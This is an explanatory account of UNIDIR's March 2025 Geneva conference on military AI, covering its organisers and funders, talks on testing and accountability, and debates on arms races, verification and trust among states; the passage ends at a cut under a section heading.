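# The UNIDIR Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025

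## What was the conference, and who took part?

The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025 was a two-day public meeting about what artificial intelligence means for armed forces, arms control and international security. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held it on 27 and 28 March 2025 at the UN's Palais des Nations in Geneva and streamed it online. It was the first in a planned annual series, and the second took place in June 2026. Anyone could attend, according to UNIDIR's event page, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025*, which includes the full agenda. Remote viewers could send in questions through a web link.

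### UNIDIR, RAISE and the six themes

UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme organised the conference. UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded by voluntary contributions. It studies disarmament and arms control and brings together people who work on them, but it cannot make rules for states.

The conference was part of a longer project, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR launched with Microsoft in March 2024. UNIDIR's *RAISE* page lists 26 members, and some others prefer not to be listed. The listed members include staff of Microsoft, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Kenya's defence ministry, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Diplomatic Academy of Russia. Being a member does not commit anyone to a position.

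RAISE first met in Bellagio, Italy, to review how armed forces were using AI and identify areas that needed guidance. According to UNIDIR, the participants came mainly from industry and research, with a few from governments. They chose six areas, and *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) describes them and makes recommendations for each. A year later, the six areas became the programme for the Geneva conference.

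| Theme | What the Bellagio group had in mind | Session in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and capacity building | A lexicon of how different states use words such as "autonomy" and "control"; a catalogue of risks | Day 2: a panel and four talks |
| Trust-building | Trust among states, in the technology, and in the people who build and use it | Day 2: a panel of six ambassadors |
| The human element | What human control or oversight should mean at each stage of a system's life | Day 2: a panel and two talks |
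| Data practices | Bias in training data; where data come from and who buys them | Day 1: four talks |
| Life cycle management | Who answers for a system from design and purchase through to its retirement | Day 1: four talks |
| Addressing destabilization | Arms races, proliferation, hybrid warfare and disruption of whole societies | Day 1: four talks |

The talks were either "lightning talks" of five or ten minutes or "deep-dives" of about half an hour. Some only loosely matched their headings. For example, the Dutch defence ministry's account of how it wrote its AI strategy appeared under destabilization.

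UNIDIR invited proposals from anyone, and a jury of five helped review the abstracts. All five jurors are on the RAISE membership list, as are eleven of the people on the agenda. So the conference was open, but RAISE members played a large part in choosing what the audience heard and presented a fair amount of it themselves.

### Resolution 79/239 and the April deadline

The date mattered because the UN was collecting opinions on military AI. The General Assembly had adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), identifies it as the Assembly's first resolution on the subject. Earlier talks on military AI in general had taken place among groups of states outside the UN.

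In its 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, the UN General Assembly affirmed that existing international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, from before design to decommissioning. The resolution did not cover civilian AI. The Assembly listed dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the technology to non-state groups. It also noted possible benefits, including better protection of civilians. It asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views and report on them in time for its next session, which opened in September 2025. It also asked him to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

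Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, wrote to civil society, scientists and companies on 13 February 2025. The letter (UNODA, 2025) set a submission deadline of 11 April, two weeks after the conference closed, so participants could draw on the two days of discussion in Geneva when writing their submissions. Late submissions would go on the office's website but not into the report, and all the non-state contributions together were limited to 30,000 words. UNIDIR also published a briefing note to help states with their submissions. The Assembly had separately encouraged UN bodies to convene exchanges on military AI, as the conference did, although RAISE was already nine months old when the resolution passed.

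The Assembly wanted views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". These are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. States have already been discussing them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms, and a Group of Governmental Experts now continues that work. The resolution covered all other military uses of AI, including intelligence, logistics, training, cyber operations, and software that advises commanders.

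International humanitarian law, the other term that recurs throughout the conference, governs conduct in armed conflict. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and take precautions before they strike. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to check, before adopting a new weapon, whether it would break the law. Afina and Persi Paoli argue that one check may not be enough for an AI system because its behaviour can change afterwards.

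### Speakers and audience

Three UN officials opened the first day: Nakamitsu; Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office; and Nur Sulyna Abdullah of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. Nakamitsu read a message from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, who wanted humans to always keep control of life-and-death decisions.

The trust-building panel on the second afternoon consisted of six ambassadors: Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, Bilal Ahmad of Pakistan, Shen Jian of China, Camille Petit of France, Song Si-jin of South Korea and Leonardo Bencini of Italy. Of these six countries, China, France and Pakistan have nuclear weapons. On the first day, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, was the only guest in a half-hour conversation with UNIDIR and the audience.

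Jeroen van der Vlugt came from the Dutch defence ministry and Pak Shun Ng from Singapore's. Iveren Dusai-Adam of the Nigerian Navy and Bagus Jatmiko of the Indonesian Navy were panellists. Ng spoke twice, first on a lunchtime panel about the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Netherlands set up this expert body through REAIM, a series of state-led summits on military AI held outside the UN since 2023.

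The companies ranged from multinationals to specialist firms and extended well beyond the arms trade. Michael Karimian spoke for Microsoft and Paree Zarolia for Google. Chief executive David Sully and head of defence Ben Fawcett spoke for Advai, a London firm that tests AI systems. Arnaud Valli represented Comand AI, which makes software for military commanders. Employees of Hitachi and Volvo Cars gave short talks.

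Many participants were academics and researchers. They included Moses Khanyile, who runs a defence AI research unit at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, and Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua. Vadim Kozyulin came from the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, Paolo Benanti from the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, and Jane Pinelis and Kerstin Vignard from the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The Peace Research Institute Oslo says it sent five people, and two of them gave talks. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the session on life cycle management.

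The affiliations listed on the agenda include no organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, though some peace groups attended in the audience or planned to. Project Ploughshares, for example, announced in *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* that its researcher Branka Marijan would attend.

People with less standing took part by presenting posters outside the room. Eduardo Migon of the Brazilian Army's engineering institute argued in *Data Governance in Military AI* (2025) that countries such as Brazil could help make military data sets more representative. In the same collection, Lara Arekat, a recent master's graduate, proposed an AI council for the Gulf states, and Adeela Jawad, a doctoral student from Lahore, proposed a set of rules for India and Pakistan.

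The agenda lists no US government officials, and the accounts by PRIO and the UN's news service mention none. None of these sources lists the audience, so American diplomats may well have attended, and their absence from the agenda is not evidence of a boycott or a policy. Speakers from American companies and universities had several places on the programme.

After the event, UNIDIR reported nearly 500 participants. But UNIDIR (2025) had given the same figure on 6 March, three weeks before the conference, as a forecast of in-person and online attendance combined. An earlier version of the post-event article also gives the figure in the future tense. It is therefore best read as an expected or registered total. No published figure separates in-person from online participants. The other reported figure, "over 50 global experts", is consistent with the agenda, which lists 59 people, including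 six UNIDIR staff.

### Who paid

Microsoft, UNIDIR's partner in RAISE, co-sponsored the conference. Advai also gave money, according to Afina and Mannsperger's acknowledgements in *Benchmark I*, the first of three UNIDIR reports on the event. The acknowledgements also list the funders of the AI work of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme: Microsoft and the governments of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Korea and Switzerland. Four of those six governments had an ambassador on the closing panel. The other two ambassadors on the panel were from China and Pakistan, which are not listed as funders.

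Both corporate sponsors supplied speakers. Karimian and Sully sat on the same panel of "tech leaders", and Fawcett had 35 minutes on technical validation. Karimian was also one of the five jurors, who acted in a personal capacity. Nothing in the record suggests that sponsorship bought a place on the programme. However, Advai's business is testing AI systems, and its two speakers argued that armies should have theirs tested. Their evidence may be sound, but the company has a commercial interest in persuading armies.

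### What was published

The agenda and the Secretary-General's message date from the event. The agenda is good evidence of who had a slot and on what subject, but not of what they said. The message, which UNIDIR (2025) posted in full, is one page long and states Guterres's position, not the conference's. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics* page links to a full recording on YouTube, the only complete record of what speakers said. The posters followed in April 2025. They are short proposals that present their authors' views, and their inclusion in the exhibition does not mean UNIDIR shares those views.

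Press coverage was thin. The most useful piece came from the UN's own news service, where Maigné, in *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, quoted company executives, UN officials and two of the ambassadors directly. Her quotations are more valuable than her framing, because she opens by saying that UN experts and leaders of "big tech" insist the AI race must slow down, but nobody she quotes asks for that. Outside the UN, the Vietnamese state newspaper Nhan Dan covered the event in *Experts warn about security and ethical aspects of artificial intelligence*, which emphasised arms races. PRIO's brief note on its own delegation records a complaint that experts still lacked clear definitions of "responsible AI" and of "AI assurance", which means measuring, testing and communicating how far a system meets stated requirements.

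The fullest written account of the conference is the three Benchmark reports, which UNIDIR published in June 2026, some fifteen months after the event and ahead of the second conference. Yasmin Afina and Jan Hendrik Mannsperger covered governance in *Benchmark I*, technology in *Benchmark II* (2026) and use cases in *Benchmark III* (2026). The reports summarise the discussions by theme in the authors' own words and name the speakers in notes, so it can be hard to tell where a speaker's point ends and the authors' interpretation begins.

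The reports also come from insiders. Afina, one of the authors, was the contact person for the conference, moderated one panel and spoke on another, and the reports draw on her remarks there about humanitarian law. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who reviewed *Benchmark I*, heads the programme that ran the event and chaired the ambassadors' panel. The reports carry the usual notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the UN or UNIDIR. They also contain small slips. For example, one note in *Benchmark I* puts the ambassadors' panel on the first day, while another correctly puts it on the second. The recording is a better source for any claim that depends on a speaker's exact words.

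These records include no negotiated outcome document, whereas the REAIM summits end with a text that some of the invited states adopt. The Geneva agenda left no time to draft one, since the ambassadors finished at five o'clock and Persi Paoli then closed the conference with 15 minutes of remarks.

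## What did speakers say about using and testing AI in defence?

### The Dutch defence strategy

Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, gave the conference's fullest account of how a military organisation adopts AI. He spoke for half an hour about a strategy for 2023 to 2027. Afina and Mannsperger summarise the talk in *Benchmark I* and *Benchmark II*. The Dutch planners treated AI as one part of data science, because simpler techniques can work better when data are scarce.

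Van der Vlugt named four "enablers", the things a ministry needs before AI is of much use to it:

- powerful information technology
- data governance, meaning rules on who owns a set of data, who answers for its quality and who may use it
- knowledge and skills
- a culture in which people consult data before they decide.

He estimated that data governance takes roughly 80 per cent of the effort needed to get an AI system to work. Afina and Mannsperger give no measurement behind the figure, so it is best read as an experienced manager's estimate. Dutch Ministry of Defence officials also described data governance as a problem in the *Defensie Strategie Data Science en AI 2023-2027*, conceding that ownership of data and responsibility for its quality were still open to dispute inside the organisation. The ministry's solution is to have each command govern its own data under a central framework.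 When the ministry built a digital model of its naval vessels with research partners, the main technical difficulty was deciding which data to include and how to weigh them.

Culture was the hardest of the four to change because officers are used to relying on experience and seniority. The ministry ran exercises in which staff compared decisions they made alone with decisions they made using AI. The concern about technology was that private companies own much of the infrastructure, which limits a ministry's control over its own systems.

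The Dutch began using AI in logistics and business operations, where software for managing stock, purchasing and finance already produced orderly data. Autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and military decision-making were to come later. That order seems to describe practice more than formal policy, because the written strategy lists five fields of use without ranking them. It is also out of date, since the Dutch Ministry of Defence's 2025 *Digitale Transformatie Strategie* calls for broad use of AI in both military and business processes, with priority for those that contribute directly to readiness and combat power.

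Van der Vlugt gave the example of the Goalkeeper, a gun on Dutch naval ships that shoots at incoming missiles and works largely by itself. He did not count it as AI. It runs on an optimisation algorithm, which he considered more reliable for that job than a more elaborate AI system would be. However, the ministry's strategy defines AI broadly enough to include devices that analyse their surroundings and start actions independently, and the Goalkeeper arguably does both. Under a narrow definition, rules for "military AI" could cover a program that forecasts demand for spare parts but not a gun that fires on its own.

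### Language models for soldiers and peacekeepers

Tens of thousands of Dutch personnel began using public large language models without waiting for the strategy. These programs, which generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, ran on platforms unsuited to sensitive government information. The ministry responded by building a version with no internet connection.

The description matches DefGPT, a chat service that the ministry has run since November 2024. According to the Algorithm Register's *DefGPT* entry, a public notice last updated in August 2026, DefGPT runs on the ministry's own infrastructure, and staff use it to summarise documents, draft text and write code. It now uses an open model from OpenAI. The June 2026 version of the entry links to that model's documentation, which dates from August 2025, so DefGPT must have used a different model when van der Vlugt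 spoke.

The United States has since gone much further with commercial models. The GenAI.mil website opened in December 2025, when the War Department invited its employees to use a special version of Google's Gemini, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Two months later it had more than a million users, Chomsky reported in *U.S. Department of War's GenAI.mil reaches one million users*.

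Avishan Bodjnoud of UN Peace Operations described how language models trained on the records of past peacekeeping missions would help uniformed personnel find out how earlier missions had handled similar problems. By March 2025 the UN had run 71 such missions over nearly eight decades, and most of what its staff had learned was scattered across reports and debriefings. The older records also contain biases from their time, and one possible remedy was to add synthetic data.

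In their account of the talk in *Benchmark III*, Afina and Mannsperger report a "critical design limitation": language models cannot support decisions in a live operation, because their training data end at a fixed date. The fixed date does not rule this out, because a model can also answer from documents supplied with the question that were not in its training data. This technique, called retrieval, was already common in March 2025. The ministry now gives DefGPT its military context this way, connecting the model to internal data sources instead of training it further. Those sources could in principle include reports from the same morning.

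Two better reasons for caution are that language models produce plausible text that may be false, and that many peacekeepers work where connections are poor, so current reports might never reach the model. Bodjnoud's project kept a human in the decision loop as a fixed design principle.

### Civilian tools, military uses

Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association explained how civilian AI becomes military. Armed forces look for the same qualities that make a system sell, such as adaptability and a wide range of uses. Liu's example was Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in 2017. The project reportedly began by using a commercial image-recognition algorithm, readily available online, to gather intelligence for missions with uncrewed vehicles.

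The same can happen with federated learning, in which several devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central computer. Engineers developed it to protect people's privacy, but frontline units can now use it to train AI locally without exposing data about where they are.

Afina and Mannsperger infer that every commercial breakthrough becomes, in principle, a military capability, and they write that Maven's platform became one for warfighting within a month. A short talk about a single programme is weak support for such a broad claim, and the example concerns analysing images, not firing weapons. The claim also sits uneasily with van der Vlugt's estimate that four-fifths of the work lies in the data. If that is right, obtaining the algorithm is a small part of the job, and most armies will take far longer than a month to use it well.

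The case for regulating uses of AI is stronger than the case for regulating types of technology. If a general-purpose model can change hands and purpose without any redesign, rules based on the type of technology will apply to it just as they did before. A related gap, according to Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, is that when a state adapts a commercial system for military use, the original developer may have no formal responsibility for the result.

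Troels Boe, an adviser to Denmark's technology ambassador in Silicon Valley, discussed cheap commercial drones. The main defence against them is jamming, which drowns out the radio signals between a drone and its operator. A drone that navigates by comparing the terrain with a stored map can fly without those signals. Jamming therefore works less well against more autonomous drones, which gives anyone who expects to face it a reason to want more autonomy. Boe also said that drones can fly over the fences and checkpoints that protect a site at ground level. Police, civil aviation authorities and armed forces share responsibility for that airspace under separate laws.

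The war in Ukraine supports Boe's reasoning, though autonomy is not the only way to counter jamming. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's 2025 strategy describes Ukrainian units switching frequencies automatically and flying drones on fibre-optic cables. The trend towards autonomy has still continued. At a trade event in May 2026, van der Vlugt contrasted early drone use in Ukraine, when each drone had its own operator, with swarms approaching 50 or 100 drones per operator, according to IO+'s *The march to a digital military has to speed up* (2026).

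### Three kinds of test

Ben Fawcett of Advai, a testing company that helped pay for the conference, argued that armed forces need to run three different tests before they rely on an AI system, such as a program that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs.

1. **Reliability.** Does the program perform as its developer claims? Testers run it on the kind of photographs it was built for and count its mistakes.
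2. **Robustness.** Does it still work when the input differs from its training data? Snow, smoke or a town in ruins may be enough to confuse it.
3. **Security.** Can it withstand someone who is trying to fool it? An opponent might change how a vehicle looks, or tamper with the image.

Good results on one test do not reliably predict good results on the others. A program that does very well on summer photographs may fail in snow, and one that copes with snow may still be fooled by an opponent who searches for its weak points. The tests also require different expertise, so a ministry cannot cover them all by having one team do more of the same testing.

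According to Fawcett's talk, an attacker may be able to succeed without breaking the system, by making commanders doubt it so that they hesitate when it was supposed to help them act quickly. A planted false alarm could also spread through allied intelligence networks before anyone noticed the error.

Fawcett wanted AI systems to be tested throughout development. A team that first tests a system at the end has little room to fix the problems it finds. In *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), a page on Advai's own website, he went on to promote a British scheme for comparing AI systems before the government buys them.

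Even good testing has limits. In a poster from the second conference, included in UNIDIR's *AISE26 Posters Presentations* (2026), RAND Europe researchers argue that every military AI capability also gives an opponent something new to attack. They found that current governance concentrates on technical remedies such as testing and pays too little attention to recovery and containing escalation after a system fails.

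### What to test for, and whom to hold responsible

Jane Pinelis and Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory distinguished responsible AI from AI assurance, two terms that people often use interchangeably. Responsible AI describes what a system should do and what its makers and users owe to others. AI assurance checks a system against whatever requirements the testers are given.

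Commitments to responsible AI and assurance are each weak without the other. If a ministry signs up to responsible AI but measures nothing, nobody can check whether it keeps its promise. If it relies on assurance alone, testers could rigorously certify that a system meets a harmful specification. Paree Zarolia of Google gave a practical example in her talk on developing language models. Google uses people and other AI models to provoke bad answers, a practice known as red teaming, but its staff must first judge what a good answer to a contested question would be, which no measurement can settle.

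Pinelis and Vignard also preferred "trustworthy" to "trust", which has hundreds of definitions. A trustworthy system reliably does what it should, and does not do what it should not, as long as people use it correctly. Testers can gather evidence of this only for a particular setting, so they have to make the case again when a system moves to a new one. Valli said this becomes harder as armed forces increasingly connect systems from different developers and countries, because the combination may behave in ways that no test of its parts would have predicted.

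Defence organisations have changed what "responsible" AI means, putting less weight than civilian usage does on privacy, social well-being and explainability, and more on reliability, safety and the ability to govern a system. Drexx Laggui, of the Philippines' Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center, gave a strong reason to keep explainability a priority. After an incident, investigators cannot work out what happened, why, and who was responsible unless someone can reconstruct how the system reached its output.

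His investigation would start with the purchase documents, which date from long before the incident. It would then cover the test results, the record of known faults and how people dealt with them, the training data, and the source code, including any third-party code. Secrecy rules often keep investigators from seeing this material. Even when they get access, a large model may have produced more logs than people can read without the help of another AI system.

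The two obstacles need different remedies. Explainability matters for working out why a system produced a particular output. But most of the items on Laggui's list are ordinary records, and an investigator with the right clearance could learn from them that a ministry had bought a system with a known fault, even if the model itself stayed opaque. Access to these records may therefore settle questions of human responsibility that explainable AI could not. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross added that the end of a system's life had received the least attention of any stage. Armed forces that retire or sell a system still need to keep its records in case there is a later inquiry.

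### Auditable, controllable, transparent, secure

Simon Polichinel von der Maase and Alexa Timlick of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) presented ACTS, a framework for running AI systems day to day. The name stands for auditable, controllable, transparent and secure. The framework grew out of work on forecasting armed conflict. One forecasting system made measurably accurate predictions, but its intended users did not trust it, and performance data did not change their minds. The researchers concluded that the users were right, because people who cannot question a system or learn how it fails have good reason not to trust it.

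They supported the framework with three examples of failures, which Afina and Mannsperger do not name. In the first, hidden automation and missing safeguards in a flight-control system undermined the judgement of the people relying on it, with fatal results. These people had assumed the system was working without checking the evidence.

The second took place at a trading firm, where a software update reached only seven of eight servers and led to disaster within 45 minutes. The details match Knight Capital, a US firm, on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy the new code to the eighth server and nobody checked the work, SiliconANGLE (2013) reported. According to a press release from the SEC, the US securities regulator, the firm's system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

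The third was a public health forecast that was accurate at first but later overestimated cases by 140 per cent. Its users lost confidence in it and eventually abandoned it.

The four requirements answer failures of this kind. To make a system auditable, its operators document data, model versions and performance, and keep checking it after launch. The health forecast needed this. A person can always stop or correct a controllable system, and the staff practise doing so. Knight shows why practice matters. Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the regulator's finding that the firm had no adequate procedures to guide employees when something went seriously wrong. The PRIO researchers use "transparency" to mean giving users the information they need and leaving out the rest, as a car's dashboard does for drivers. A secure system "fails loudly", meaning that it alerts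 people promptly when something looks wrong instead of carrying on.

Afina and Mannsperger call all three cases failures of AI systems, but that does not fit Knight, where ordinary trading software ran old code left on a server. The case still supports the framework, because it shows how much damage careless operation can cause with any software. It does not help with problems specific to machine learning, such as explaining a model's output. Three failures can show that safeguards were missing, but not that an organisation that adopts all four requirements will do better, and *Benchmark II* includes no trial of the framework.

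### The technology leaders' panel

On the second morning, five speakers from companies, a foundation and a university discussed many of the same problems from the developer's side. According to Maigné's report, David Sully, Advai's chief executive, said, "We see these systems fail all the time," and added that making them fail is easier than people think. Developers agree that AI should be fair, secure and robust, but those principles do not tell them how to make it so. Sully said that what robustness means for a given system was a very hard technical question, still unanswered as of March 2025.

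He also described a shortage of skills. Far more people learn to build AI systems than to break them, so organisations that buy AI often cannot check the seller's claims. Advai profits from that gap, but Jibu Elias of the Mozilla Foundation, which has no testing service to sell in this market, also supported independent testing. Afina and Mannsperger cite him for the view that independent testing capacity deserves as much priority as new norms.

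Valli said of Comand AI, "We look for profitability as well." He called the responsibility in this line of work enormous and said that reliability was sometimes very hard to find. He also warned that developers can lose touch with battlefield conditions in which their code may lead to deaths. Michael Karimian of Microsoft argued that firms have a responsibility to share what they learn and should break down the barriers between them. He wanted a common definition of reliability, with thresholds that a system must reach before anyone deploys it. This is close to what Sully said was missing, though neither of them is on record as proposing a number.

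Elias criticised the industry for putting speed and sophistication ahead of responsibility, in the spirit of Silicon Valley's motto "move fast and break things". He wanted developers to think about consequences from the earliest stages.

Maigné's opening claim that experts and technology leaders wanted the AI race slowed goes well beyond this. Elias comes closest to supporting it. *Benchmark I* includes a sentence defending "a slower, more deliberate pace" directly after his remarks but does not attribute it to a speaker, so it may be Afina and Mannsperger's own comment. Sully supported regulation but doubted that anyone could enforce it internationally. Karimian asked for safeguards and cooperation. Valli argued almost the opposite, that regulation will nearly always trail technology and a rule in one country will not stop development in another, so governments should decide which values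 and legal standards they will not give up. Nur Sulyna Abdullah of the International Telecommunication Union said that AI was outpacing people's ability to manage its risks, but the remedy she proposed was continuing dialogue between policy and technical experts.

These speakers all wanted oversight to catch up, which is different from wanting a slower race. Van der Vlugt has since called for more speed. In May 2026 he complained that the first of the Netherlands' new submarines would not arrive until around 2035 and would be old by then, IO+ reported. He wants the ministry to buy more off-the-shelf products and adapt its ways of working to them.

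## What was said about strategic and nuclear stability?

The conference spent very little time on nuclear weapons. No session dealt with them, and the only talk with them in its title, by Joon Baek of Columbia University, lasted five minutes. Strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or start an arms race, came up more often, but in scattered remarks across two lunch panels, a few short talks and the ambassadors' session on trust.

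UNIDIR's agenda included a 95-minute segment called "Addressing Destabilization". Its four talks covered the military use of civilian technology, the Dutch defence strategy, drones and the manipulation of information.

### Manipulation, arms races and the threshold for force

Krishnakumar Gurumurthy of Volvo Cars spoke about manipulation. He was less worried about false information than about slow changes in how people interpret what they see. AI makes it easy to profile people, write material tailored to each of them and deliver it on a large scale. Over time, such campaigns could change which threats a population takes seriously and which institutions it trusts. The bodies that manage conflicts and negotiate security agreements might then lose their legitimacy, though this is a hypothesis, as Afina and Mannsperger report no case of it happening.

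Members of the Global Commission, the expert body set up by the Netherlands, addressed nuclear questions more directly at lunch on the first day. One of the commission's four workstreams was studying AI in nuclear command and control, the danger of an arms race in military AI, and whether AI might lower the threshold for using force. It was also examining fears that language models could help people acquire weapons of mass destruction. Afina and Mannsperger list these as subjects of study but do not explain how any of the dangers would arise.

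*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes several ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. If AI lets one state continuously track another's nuclear forces, the second state may doubt that those forces would survive an attack. It then has a reason to use them early in a crisis or to build more. Leaders under stress may also trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias. If the same network serves nuclear and conventional forces, a cyberattack meant for the conventional side could look like an attempt to disable the nuclear one.

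In all three cases a human still gives the order to launch, so a promise to keep humans in charge of that order would not remove these dangers.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

The title of Maigné's article refers to AI's "Oppenheimer moment", a comparison with the invention of the atomic bomb. The speakers who examined this comparison most closely focused more on its limits.

Baek first compared the supply of nuclear and AI technology. Building a nuclear weapon in the mid-twentieth century took scarce materials, heavy industry and knowledge that a few governments kept secret. Those governments could slow the spread of weapons by restricting what they sold. AI developers, by contrast, use widely available hardware and data that are largely public or for sale, and many release their models for anyone to download.

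The second difference is detection. Other countries can detect a nuclear test without permission because it shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles. AI leaves no comparable trace. A drone that seems to act intelligently may have a remote pilot, and a building full of powerful chips could be used to forecast the weather. To check, inspectors would need access to source code, training data and operating logs, which Afina and Mannsperger describe as far more intrusive than any existing arms control arrangement.

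Hardware is the easiest part to track because chips have serial numbers, few companies make them, and export controls already apply to them. But Baek concluded that rivals would not open their systems to each other without some trust, so building trust has to come before verification. For now, he wanted states to invest in modest confidence-building measures such as hotlines and regular talks. Nuclear history is somewhat encouraging because even enemies who deeply mistrusted each other set up such arrangements.

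Baek spoke for five minutes and may not have said all of this. Two of the Benchmark reports discuss the talk at some length, and some of the detail may be Afina's, since she had co-written a 2023 Chatham House article entitled "The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI".

David Sully of Advai, who used to work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which monitors the world for nuclear explosions, had encountered the same problem in practice. According to Maigné, he said that AI-guided weapons lack the forensic signatures of nuclear arms, which makes international rules hard to police. He called this "the bit nobody wants to address".

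### Does trust have to come first?

Baek and Sully are persuasive on detection. The claim that trust must come before verification is weaker, because states have often negotiated inspections because they did not trust each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. Sully's former employer also operates monitoring stations even though the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. In these cases, governments needed a shared interest in a limit and a way to check compliance that they could accept.

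A better reason to expect trouble with AI is that inspecting a system can mean giving it away. An inspector can count missiles without taking one, but anyone who copies a model's code and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model. A workable scheme would have to let inspectors confirm particular facts about a system without giving them the rest.

The claim that barriers to entry are low is also too broad. The most capable models are closed, and training them takes large clusters of specialised chips that few organisations can afford. These clusters occupy big buildings and use a lot of electricity, so the nuclear comparison works better for them than Baek suggests. It works badly for small systems, because a program that recognises vehicles can run on a chip inside a drone, and software that sorts early-warning data may not need a large data centre either.

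Serial numbers can help establish who bought a chip, but not what it is computing, and a company can rent computing power in another country without importing any chips. Chip tracking could therefore support a limit on training the largest models if inspectors could also check how people used the chips, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether a human controls a particular weapon.

### The ambassadors on trust

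Persi Paoli's panel of six ambassadors closed the second day. Asked for one action that would build trust between countries, Shen Jian of China said that "we need to define a line of national security" for export controls on high technology.

He argued more broadly, as Afina and Mannsperger summarise it, that the controls are a main cause of distrust. Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold back China's development, and takes reported pressure on other countries to restrict sales as confirmation. Governments can defend almost any restriction by saying that the technology might help an army. Shen warned that without trust, each power would develop AI alone, resulting in "technological feudalism". Rival AI blocs would also weaken the forums where both sides still meet, including the talks on autonomous weapons and the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva.

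China's proposals are based on two slogans from President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. "AI for Good" means that no power should use AI to entrench its military superiority or undermine strategic stability, and that states should regulate military AI in tiers. "AI for All" reflects China's view that the gap between advanced and poorer countries is a security problem, because unequal development can destabilize whole regions.

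Shen was presenting a national position. Export controls feed Chinese mistrust, but fear of what China's armed forces might do with the technology also led governments to adopt them. The Netherlands, whose ambassador was on the same panel, restricts exports of advanced chipmaking machines. Neither Maigné nor *Benchmark I* records a reply from the ambassador on this point.

That ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, described trust as slow to build and easy to damage. He wanted states to share their methods for assessing risks and testing systems, and to test AI in realistic conditions to find failures before deploying it. Sharing methods is more achievable than Baek's inspections, since a ministry can explain how it tests without handing over code. It could make accidents less likely, but it would not replace inspections, because a state can publish its methods and still hide its results. In den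 Bosch also wanted AI considered together with cyber, quantum and space technology.

Song Si-jin of South Korea thought the arms control community had useful experience to offer, but warned that frameworks designed for weapons of mass destruction might not cover the new problems. He said states should face the differences directly instead of relying on familiar analogies. Bilal Ahmad of Pakistan said that legitimate rules must represent different regions and levels of development, and include states with significant military and technological capacity. Maigné mentions that the French and Italian ambassadors also answered, but not what they said, and *Benchmark I* cites neither.

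Shen's complaint complicates the idea of tracking chips. Baek treats export controls as a head start, because they already require sellers to pay attention to where chips go. But China sees the same controls as a reason to distrust the countries that would do the tracking. If trust has to come first, building verification on those controls could damage the trust it depends on.

One option is to track chips without withholding them. Omran Sharaf, the Emirati minister, described how South Korean and American partners took part in his country's nuclear programme under extensive transparency and verification arrangements. A similar deal on chips would offer access in return for inspection. This would partly meet Shen's objection, but the United States and its allies would have to sell technology they now restrict.

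The UN General Assembly again adopted a Chinese resolution on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology at its 2026 session, according to *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), a Korean-language report from the Chinese state media outlet CGTN. China's foreign ministry used the occasion to criticise countries that build technological barriers.

### Misidentification on the India–China border

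Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori of the Centre for Public Policy and Good Governance gave the conference's most specific account of how AI might start a crisis. India and China both have nuclear weapons and dispute their mountain border. Twenty Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a clash there in June 2020.

Kori discussed three uses of AI that the two sides were reportedly considering: drones to watch remote terrain, facial recognition to identify intruders, and software that predicts incidents from past records and sensor data. Each could mistake a herder, a civilian traveller or a friendly patrol for a threat. Commanders could act on the error before anyone corrected it, and it may take little to start a fight there. An opponent could also hack the connected systems.

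He proposed a joint India–China mechanism to handle technical and legal problems with AI at the border. It would be narrower than a treaty and would not require either side to disclose its code. Afina and Mannsperger cite no incident in which AI has misidentified someone there. Better surveillance could also calm a crisis by showing that a suspected incursion was harmless. Whether AI does more to calm or escalate a crisis would depend on its error rate and on whether officers check an alarm before they respond.

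### The Biden–Xi statement

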